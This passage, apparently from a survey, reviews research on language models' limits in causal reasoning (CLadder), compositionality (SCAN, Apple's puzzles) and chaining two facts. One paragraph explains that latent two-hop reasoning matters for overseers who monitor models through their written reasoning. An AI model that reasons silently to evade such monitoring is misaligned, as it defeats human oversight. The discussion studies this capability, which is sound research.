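| Model | All questions | Seeing | Acting | Imagining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
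| Random guessing | 49% | 50% | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-4 with guided steps | 70% | 83% | 67% | 62% |

The human score for this test is 82%, from one expert who answered 50 of the questions. With so few questions, that score could easily be off by ten points.

GPT-4 did about as well with invented words (63%) as with sensible stories (62%), so it was probably not reciting facts, but neither score was far above chance. Jin and colleagues checked each of its guided steps. It read the graph almost perfectly and got 99% of the final calculations right, so weak arithmetic does not explain the low scores. It was right only about half the time when identifying the type of causal question and when deriving the formula.

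### Later models on CLadder

Reasoning models passed the human score in 2025. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 92.2% for o3-mini and 89.0% for o1 on a sample of 100 questions.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 9,866 newly generated questions. Without reasoning, scores rose from 55.5% for GPT-3.5 to 71.0% for GPT-4, 81.4% for GPT-5.5 and 84.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Turning on reasoning at a medium setting added 9 to 15 points within a single model, raising GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 91.7%, GPT-5.5 from 81.4% to 94.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84.4% to 93.5%. The rise in scores without reasoning had some other cause, and model size is only one possibility.

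Another possible explanation is that the newer models saw CLadder in training. Its questions have been public since 2023, and copies have spread widely. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on public CLadder questions, and every model's score rose from between 52% and 64% to above 94%. The models improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which suggests that they were learning simple patterns.

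Clarke and colleagues confirmed that such patterns exist by training a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees. It received only surface features of each question, such as its length, whether it contained certain phrases, and which of its first two numbers was larger. It scored 87%. The table compares the random forest with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the question types.

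| Question type (level) | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of an outcome (seeing) | 93.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| Whether two causes of one effect influence each other (seeing) | 100.0% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Average effect of an action (acting) | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Effect through an intermediate step (imagining) | 81.5% | 87.2% | 93.5% |
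| Counterfactual with fixed rules instead of probabilities (imagining) | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% |

In 2023, GPT-4 with guided steps did worse at each successive level. By 2026, the level mattered less than the type of question, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on a type of first-level question. In these questions, two variables both cause a third and do not affect each other, so the answer depends only on whether the question asks if one "affects" or "does not affect" the other. GPT-5.5 with reasoning answered 94.5% of these questions correctly.

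The last row of the table is the best evidence that reasoning models do more than exploit shortcuts, because the random forest scored at chance and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 21 points from reasoning. It is not conclusive, since a language model can learn patterns that the forest's features do not capture.

### Deleted facts and a second test

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. When they removed the background and the causal graph, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

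They took this as a sign that the models had learned the question generator's patterns. Memory of ordinary facts could also explain part of the result. Many of the stories come from textbooks, so a model can supply a missing graph, or the likely direction of an effect, from its training data. Either way, the score overstates how well a model derives answers from the information given. However, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94% to 95% on the public CLadder sets with implausible or invented stories, so knowledge of the subject cannot explain most of its success on complete questions.

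GPT-5.2 was also sensitive to single words. It answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but got it wrong almost every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time.

The models did worst on CounterBench, a separate set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every OpenAI model that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%, and reasoning did not help. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. These results are a strong reason not to treat a CLadder score as a measure of general ability. They are also odd, because GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered more than 90% of the counterfactual questions on CLadder. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and an independent run with a different prompt would show whether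 the models or the set-up caused the failure.

Clarke and colleagues cite a report that o4-mini produced CLadder-style text unprompted, which suggests that the test was in its training data. But they also cite a 2024 analysis that found CLadder among the tests least open to shortcuts.

Targeted training can raise scores without a larger model. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on causal problems with reinforcement learning, and reported that the gains carried over to CLadder and the easy version of CausalProbe. According to Clarke and colleagues, that study did not examine whether the model had learned to reason or to use shortcuts.

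Even a sound score on CLadder would not measure all of causal reasoning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies the graph and all the data, so the model never has to judge whether the evidence justifies a causal conclusion. Anna's diary has no such graph, so she would have to notice for herself that she takes aspirin only on bad days.

### Scoring record: recalling causal knowledge

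| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zečević and colleagues, August 2023: models recite causal statements and cannot be causal (strong) | None with a pass mark; COPA and cause–effect pairs measure only the recall | Not applicable | Not applicable; recall itself was already at 97% on cause–effect pairs in 2023 | Not applicable | Not scored |
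| Chi and colleagues: four models lose accuracy on causal questions about new articles (narrow), and models that predict text word by word cannot reason to new causal conclusions (strong) | CausalProbe-2024, easy and hard | None found; best 75.8% and 70.1% | None found; best 75.8% and 69.2% | Both versions, as of Claude 3 Opus; later frontier models unknown | Persists, for want of a later rerun |

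### Scoring record: inferring causal structure

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, June 2023: 17 models are close to chance at inferring causes from correlations (narrow) | Corr2Cause, F1 score | RoBERTa-Large after fine-tuning, 94.7, in the same paper; no lag | None found | Reworded relations (55.5) and renamed variables (67.9); best without fine-tuning 83.8, o3-mini in four stages | Partly dissolved |
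| Jin and colleagues, December 2023: GPT-4 gets 62% on formal causal questions (narrow) | CLadder; human score 82% | DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models, up to 92.2% on 100 questions, November 2025; lag 23 months | GPT-5.6 Sol, 84.4%, October 2026; lag 34 months | Questions with single words deleted; CounterBench, at chance | Partly dissolved |

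## Compositionality: new combinations of known rules, and longer procedures

Compositionality is the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts and the way they are combined. Someone who knows what "fold the towel" and "twice" mean can follow the instruction "fold the towel twice" without having heard it before. Long multiplication and formal causal questions both require this ability, since a model must combine simple steps that it can often do one at a time. Alexander's image bet tested it in pictures. The tests in text ask either for new combinations of familiar rules or for a familiar rule applied many more times than usual.

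*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by supposing that the mind stores thoughts as structured expressions, much like sentences, whose parts can change places. A neural network stores only the strengths of its connections, so nothing in its design guarantees systematicity. They concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought, although a network might be the hardware that runs a symbol system. Their argument concerns what a design guarantees, so a network that learned every combination from examples would not refute it. Later researchers asked whether networks learn such combinations in practice.

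### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small artificial language for testing compositionality. SCAN has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Each command translates into exactly one sequence of actions, drawn from a set of six. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means two left turns before the action.

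The longer command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" works out as follows:

- "jump left" is LTURN JUMP, and "around" repeats it four times, which gives 8 actions.
- "twice" doubles this to 16.
- "walk opposite right" is RTURN RTURN WALK, and "thrice" makes it 9 actions.
- "and" puts the two parts together, for 25 actions in all.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, the standard design for machine translation at the time, to translate SCAN commands into actions. Unlike large language models, these networks had only one or two layers of at most 400 units and saw no language except SCAN commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, called splits.

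| Split | What the network had not seen in training | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| Length | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier than "jump" because its action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", while the networks saw the action JUMP only in the one-word command. When Lake and Baroni added eight combined "jump" commands to the training set, the score rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. So the networks could learn the pattern, but they needed many examples. They also made strange mistakes. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

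The "jump" split is harder for such a network than it looks to a reader of English, because nothing in the training set indicates that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", as Lake and Baroni acknowledged. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reported that about 80% of the length split's test commands contain a pattern like "walk around left thrice", which needs 24 actions and so never appears in training. A low score on that split may therefore reflect an unfamiliar pattern as well as unfamiliar length. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued more generally that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

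*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a test in which convolutional networks scored better on SCAN, but their errors were not systematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules. All these results support a narrow claim about networks trained on SCAN alone. They are weak evidence about a model that has already read billions of words of English, including "jump twice".

Two successors from 2020 use more natural sentences. In COGS, a model must convert an English sentence into its logical structure. One test is whether a model that has seen a noun only as a subject can handle it as an object. In CFQ, a model must convert a question, often about films, into a database query that would answer it. One example is whether M1 starred M2, M3 and an art director and editor of M0, where each code stands for a name. CFQ's hardest splits use the same basic parts in training and testing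 but make the combinations as different as possible.

### Least-to-most prompting

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., May 2022) reported that a large language model could solve SCAN from a few examples in its prompt, without training on the task. The method uses two prompts, one with 8 examples of breaking a long command into shorter ones and the other with 14 examples of translating short commands into actions.

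*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model breaks this command into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It translates "look right" first, and the answer goes into the prompt for "look around right", so each translation needs only one new rule.

*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that this method reached 99.7% on SCAN, while ordinary chain of thought reached 16%. The model, the prompt and a small program all contributed to the higher score.

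The prompt clearly mattered, since the examples of how to split a command made a difference of more than 80 points. A person had to write those examples, which was feasible because SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules. The model mattered too, as the same method scored 99.7%, 76.0% and 60.7% with different models, according to the survey. These scores don't isolate the effect of size, because the models differed in other ways.

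A script removed much of the difficulty of the length split. The model wrote a short Python expression, in effect "(turn right, look) × 4 × 3", and the script expanded it into 24 actions. Zhou and colleagues say they could also have taught the model to expand the expressions. But writing a long sequence and stopping in the right place had been part of the original problem. When Lake and Baroni gave their best network the correct length of each answer, its score on the length split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

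CFQ is harder for this method. Eight examples can cover the ways of splitting a SCAN command, but ordinary questions have too many kinds of structure for any short fixed prompt to cover. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* extended least-to-most prompting to such questions.

Least-to-most prompting does not remove the effect of length. The survey reports that the method's accuracy on a task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a list fell from 94.0% with four words to 74.0% with twelve, although each additional word needs the same operation.

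### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, studied how the length of a procedure affects the performance of models with reasoning training. It used puzzles whose rules stay the same while the number of pieces grows.

They used four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
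- In Checker Jumping, the player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping forwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each additional disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the total is 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

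Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times at each size. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a version without reasoning training. Reasoning helped little or not at all on easy puzzles and a great deal on medium ones. On the largest puzzles, models scored close to zero with or without it. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

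The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Scores on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping did not improve, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop general problem-solving abilities, and that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Though cautiously worded, this is a strong claim because it covers current approaches, not only the models tested. It resembles Dziri and colleagues' thesis about multiplication. Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, calling the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching human-level general intelligence "truly remote".

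If a model fails at the same puzzle size whether or not it is given the method, finding the method was probably not its main problem. The test that supplied the solution is therefore good evidence that these models execute long procedures unreliably, but much weaker evidence that they cannot work out how to solve a puzzle.

### Objections to the puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He made three main objections, some stronger than others.

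The strongest objection concerns River Crossing. The boat in Apple's larger puzzles held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs, but Apple counted failures on those puzzles against the models. In a revised version of the Apple paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argued that their finding still held because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

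Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of space or had chosen to stop. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and in one replication a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But as Lawsen noted, the models failed at eight or nine disks, well before the limit. Lack of space also doesn't explain mistakes made early in an answer, and Shojaee and colleagues added that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

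For his third objection, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy but acknowledged that he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for this puzzle are standard and probably appear in the training data, so a correct program is weak evidence of reasoning. That is plausible for this puzzle, but it also weakens their case, because a model that knows the standard program evidently knows the method.

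Marcus also acknowledged that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers for this kind of tedious problem. Apple published no human scores, so nobody can say whether the models did worse than a person working without paper.

### A rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both sides' claims on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with reasoning training. To keep answers short, each request asked for only a few moves, starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth without finishing. The limit on answer length therefore did not fully explain the failures.

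The results on River Crossing were very different. On solvable puzzles, the model succeeded with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles are long but simple, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model also had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which Shojaee and colleagues had reported collapse. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

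The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, which they suggested might be because large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran each setting only ten times, with one model, so the exact success rates are uncertain. The 100-pair result is still hard to reconcile with a general collapse of reasoning on long problems.

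### Accumulating errors

A model that understands a procedure could still fail when it has to repeat it many times, because small errors add up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a mathematical version of this explanation. A transformer has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter for the next step, which is harder when the text contains many similar ones. They suppose that each step adds a little noise, and that the model makes a mistake once the total noise crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy is:

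accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here *c* is the length of the task, *r* is the noise rate and *q* is roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. The symbols γ and Γ stand for two standard mathematical functions. If *q* is 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With *r* = 0.0001 and *c* equal to the number of moves, the simple formula gives these values for Tower of Hanoi. The noise rate is illustrative and does not come from measurements of a model.

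| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

Accuracy falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero over four additional disks, although the model's method stays the same. The drop would look like a sudden collapse on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, partly because each added disk doubles the work.

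Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. It fitted most of the results closely but failed completely on one task. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. A good fit does not prove that noise is the cause, since other processes could produce a similar curve. The formula also does not obviously explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

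If the collapse comes only from accumulated errors, correcting them at each step should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A program gave the model one position at a time and asked for the next move and the resulting position. It sampled several answers, discarded suspicious ones and accepted an answer once it led the next most common one by a fixed number of votes. The system completed the task without an error. Asking for a few moves at a time had not been enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because nothing corrected its mistakes. The result is evidence that the model can make a single move reliably, but the program handled the sequence of steps.

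### Long procedures in 2026

No published rerun of Apple's puzzles covers the frontier models of 2026, but other tests of long procedures do. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tests models on a hidden logical rule made of many terms. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of inputs and outputs. It has to remove the effect of the known terms from each example and work out the next term from what remains. There are 220 possible answers, so guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time. The number of known terms, called the depth, determines the amount of calculation.

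GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the same kinds of problems, both at a high reasoning setting, with and without code execution.

| Model | Depth | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
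| Claude Opus 4.8 | 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at depth 255 ended in server errors. Even if those count as failures, its score with code is 88%.

Koplow and colleagues also checked whether writing the program was enough without running it. After two small Qwen models had solved a problem with code, the researchers left the working program in the text, turned off code execution and gave them the next problem. Both models did no better than chance, even with three opportunities to revise their answers. Apple had similarly found that a model given the method for Tower of Hanoi could not carry it out by writing.

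*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found a similar result with simple arithmetic. Each prompt spelled out a procedure step by step, and the model only had to follow it and give the final number. The average accuracy of 15 models fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95. In many failures, the model gave no answer, skipped steps or lost track of intermediate values. The average could hide a few models that did well.

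A model can sometimes carry out a long procedure by using tools. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, calculate an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code that changes completely if any part of the input changes. The calculation has 64 rounds, and each depends on the one before. The model made three tool calls per round, 192 in all, and copied the intermediate values from one call to the next. In the hardest version, a second language model did the calculations behind the tools, and the two models still produced the whole hash. The tools divided the work into small steps, as the program had done for the million-move puzzle, but here the model kept the procedure going.

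Apple's narrow finding still holds for long calculations without tools, but these results do not support its broader conclusion, because the same models succeed when something else stores the intermediate results or checks each step. Shojaee and colleagues would answer that tools change what the test measures. They compare a model that uses code to a student who wants to use integration software in a mathematics exam. That comparison is fair if the aim is to measure calculation by hand, but less fair when the model has to write the program itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did for a randomly generated rule that they could not have memorised.

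### Scoring record: new combinations of known rules

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988: the design of neural networks does not explain systematic thought (strong) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not scored |
| Lake and Baroni, November 2017: small recurrent networks cannot extend known rules to longer commands (narrow) | SCAN, length split | Least-to-most prompting with a script, 99.7%, May 2022; lag 54 months | None found | Ordinary chain of thought, 16% in 2022; later models unknown | Dissolved with aids |

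### Scoring record: longer procedures

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025: reasoning models collapse on long puzzles (narrow) because their reasoning does not generalise (strong) | Tower of Hanoi | Single steps with voting, 20 disks, November 2025; lag five months | None found | About eight disks without voting or code, Gemini 2.5 Pro, July 2025; later models unknown | Dissolved with aids |
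| Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025: reasoning models fail from three pairs (narrow) | River Crossing, solvable puzzles only | Gemini 2.5 Pro with written reasoning, up to 100 pairs, July 2025; lag one month | None found | Four and five pairs with a boat for three | Partly dissolved |
| Koplow and colleagues, 2026: frontier models fail at depth 127 and beyond without tools (narrow) | Finding the next term of a hidden rule | GPT-5.6 Sol with code, 50 of 50 at depth 127, in the same paper; no lag | None found | Depth 127 and beyond without code, at most 3% | Dissolved with aids |

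## Chaining two known facts

Language models can fail questions that require recalling just two facts and combining them. For example, naming the chemical element whose atomic number equals Mozart's age at death requires recalling that Mozart died at 35 and that element 35 is bromine. A model may give both facts correctly when asked for each separately and still get the combined question wrong.

Researchers call each fact a hop and the item that connects them the bridge, which here is the number 35. The bridge does not appear in the question, so a model that answers without writing out intermediate steps must find it internally and use it to look up the second fact. With chain of thought, the model can write "35" first, which leaves an ordinary question about element 35.

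### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. They measured it as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only questions for which it answers both parts correctly.

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten combined questions and also asks for each fact separately.

| | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
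|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 5 | 3 |
| At least one fact missing | 1 | 1 |

Gap = 3 / (5 + 3) = 37.5%

The bottom row does not count towards the gap, because nobody would expect a model that doesn't know Mozart's age at death to name the element. The one right answer in that row is probably a guess.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test on 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower, France, Paris. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answered all 40 single-fact questions correctly. It got 12 of the 20 combined questions right in one phrasing and 14 in another, a gap of 40% or 30%. When the study's three models were wrong, they typically answered with the middle link of the chain, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

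### The claim that size does not help

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) summarises the result as a consistent failure to combine facts the models knew separately. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that this gap between knowing facts and combining them persists up to 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3.

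Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the reason inside the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge between the two facts. They converted the model's internal state partway through its calculation into probabilities for words, and checked whether Wonder's name became more likely when the prompt mentioned "Superstition" than when it mentioned another song, such as "Thriller". It did in about 70% of cases.

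To test the second step, Yang and colleagues strengthened this internal signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The first step improved clearly as models got larger, but the second hardly changed. The researchers wrote that this might point to a fundamental limitation in the design or pre-training of current models. The evidence for that is thin, because the study covered only three models from one family and measured internal signals rather than whether answers were correct.

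### Shortcuts

A model can answer a question that combines two facts without combining them itself. One example is the question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that year. But a model could answer correctly without working out the year, because many documents mention Johansson and the United States together, and the United States is a good guess for almost any question about a host country.

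Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to block both shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion public documents, as a stand-in for the models' training data, and dropped any question whose first and last items appeared in the same document. To catch guesses, they removed the name from each question and discarded the question if the model still got it right. They also threw out answers in which the model had written down the bridge.

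Yang and colleagues measure composability, the share of combined questions that a model gets right when it knows both facts, so it is roughly 100% minus the gap. A similar set of questions without these precautions gave scores about three times as high. They also examined a question set by Press and colleagues and found that in 85% of its questions, the first and last items appeared together somewhere in one public collection of text. Press and colleagues had chosen questions they thought unlikely to appear in training text, but they had not checked how often the items occurred together. If shortcuts helped GPT-3, its true gap was wider than reported.

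SOCRATES has 7,232 questions, and 41 models took the test. The table shows the composability of the two best models when they answered unaided.

| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o answered 92.8% of all questions correctly with written steps and 7.6% without them, but the lower figure depends heavily on the mix of questions. The bridge is a year in 6,975 questions and a country in only 166. The search for shared documents caused much of this imbalance by removing most questions of some types. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% without written steps on a test with equal numbers of both types.

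Yang and colleagues found that larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones without writing out their steps. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Larger models gained far more when they wrote out their steps. The researchers made the strong claim that adding parameters alone "cannot effectively enhance" this kind of reasoning.

They also followed OLMo 7B through pre-training. Its developers publish the training text in order, so the researchers could confirm that the first and last items had never appeared together. At some point in training, OLMo knew both facts for 110 questions, and it answered 13 of the combined questions correctly. For 12 of those 13, it had learned the single facts first. So even a fairly small model can combine facts without a shortcut, though it rarely does.

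### The gap in larger Llama models

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in models of one family from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used four tasks with 100 questions each:

- give the opposite of a word, in Spanish
- add 100 to a number and double the result
- name the capital of the country where a park is
- give the birth year of a book's author

Each prompt began with ten solved examples. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion.

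The claim that size does not help is too strong, since a 400-fold increase nearly halved the gap. But each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the instruction-trained version with 405 billion. GPT-4o's gap was 49% on the same four tasks and about 92% on SOCRATES, so the choice of questions can evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

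Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap also remained in models trained to reason. It was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini, against 49% for GPT-4o. They could not say what caused the larger improvement between the OpenAI models, because o4-mini is proprietary and both models can use tools.

They also checked whether Llama 3 3B represented the bridge internally when it answered correctly. For the Spanish opposites, the English opposite appeared partway through the calculation. For the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director before the correct year appeared. The model may have linked the film directly to the year, so a correct answer does not show that it combined two facts.

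### Invented facts

Researchers can rule out shortcuts from pre-training by testing models on invented facts, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) did in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They studied silent reasoning because some researchers hope to supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning, which would be more reliable if models could not do the same reasoning silently.

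The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts about fictional people. One pair, for example, was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question combining both facts, so that the models could learn how to join them. The test used combined questions about the other 243 pairs.

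The four models recalled the individual facts perfectly and chained them well when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they scored no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B, neither of which worked. One was to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second ones, so that the model would reach them in the right order. The other was to train a middle layer to represent the bridge entity, the one linking the two facts.

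Llama 3 8B scored above chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The researchers always placed the facts in logical order within a document, because models often cannot use a newly taught fact in reverse.

In the last experiment, only the first fact was new. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created the language or when it was released. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It therefore combined at most about 30% of the pairs for which it recalled both facts, a gap of roughly 70%. But no text connects a fictional person with Scala's creator, so this is some of the clearest evidence that models can combine facts unaided. The experiment used only one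 model, so it does not show how the ability changes with size.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model has to use the bridge, here Hay, in two ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to start from that word. A model that answers without writing out the intermediate step has "Hay" only in the internal form suited to producing the word, and may be unable to start from that form. Writing the word down solves the problem, because the model then reads it as ordinary text.

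### Exposure during pre-training

Karmim and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had details such as a birthday and an employer, and one friend and one enemy. A combined question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, the models got up to 97% of the single facts right and about 1% of the combined questions, whether they had 124, 354 or 774 million parameters.

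The researchers then added pre-training text that combined facts about some of the people. In the best of nine versions, the model answered 76% of new combined questions about those people. No version scored above 2% on questions about people left out of the added text. Adding only text that named the bridge did not help. Adding text that left it out, as the questions do, raised scores to between 54% and 71%. Karmim and colleagues concluded that exposure to combined facts during pre-training is necessary.

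*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a narrower condition in a small model trained on abstract symbols. The model could combine two facts even if it had seen the first only separately, but it always failed if the second had not been the second step of some other combination in training.

They explain this by what different layers learn. The lower layers found the bridge in both cases. When the model is trained on a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer, so its upper layers learn only to pass it on and never learn to look up a further fact. Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower layers share parameters, so that the part that looks up facts ran twice. This added no parameters and substantially improved accuracy on the failing questions.

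This condition fits the experiments with invented facts. No training example used Hay's birthplace as a second step, while ordinary text often goes from a programming language to its creator. The condition could also explain why countries work better than years as bridges. Yang and colleagues had already speculated that models see facts about countries together or in combination more often.

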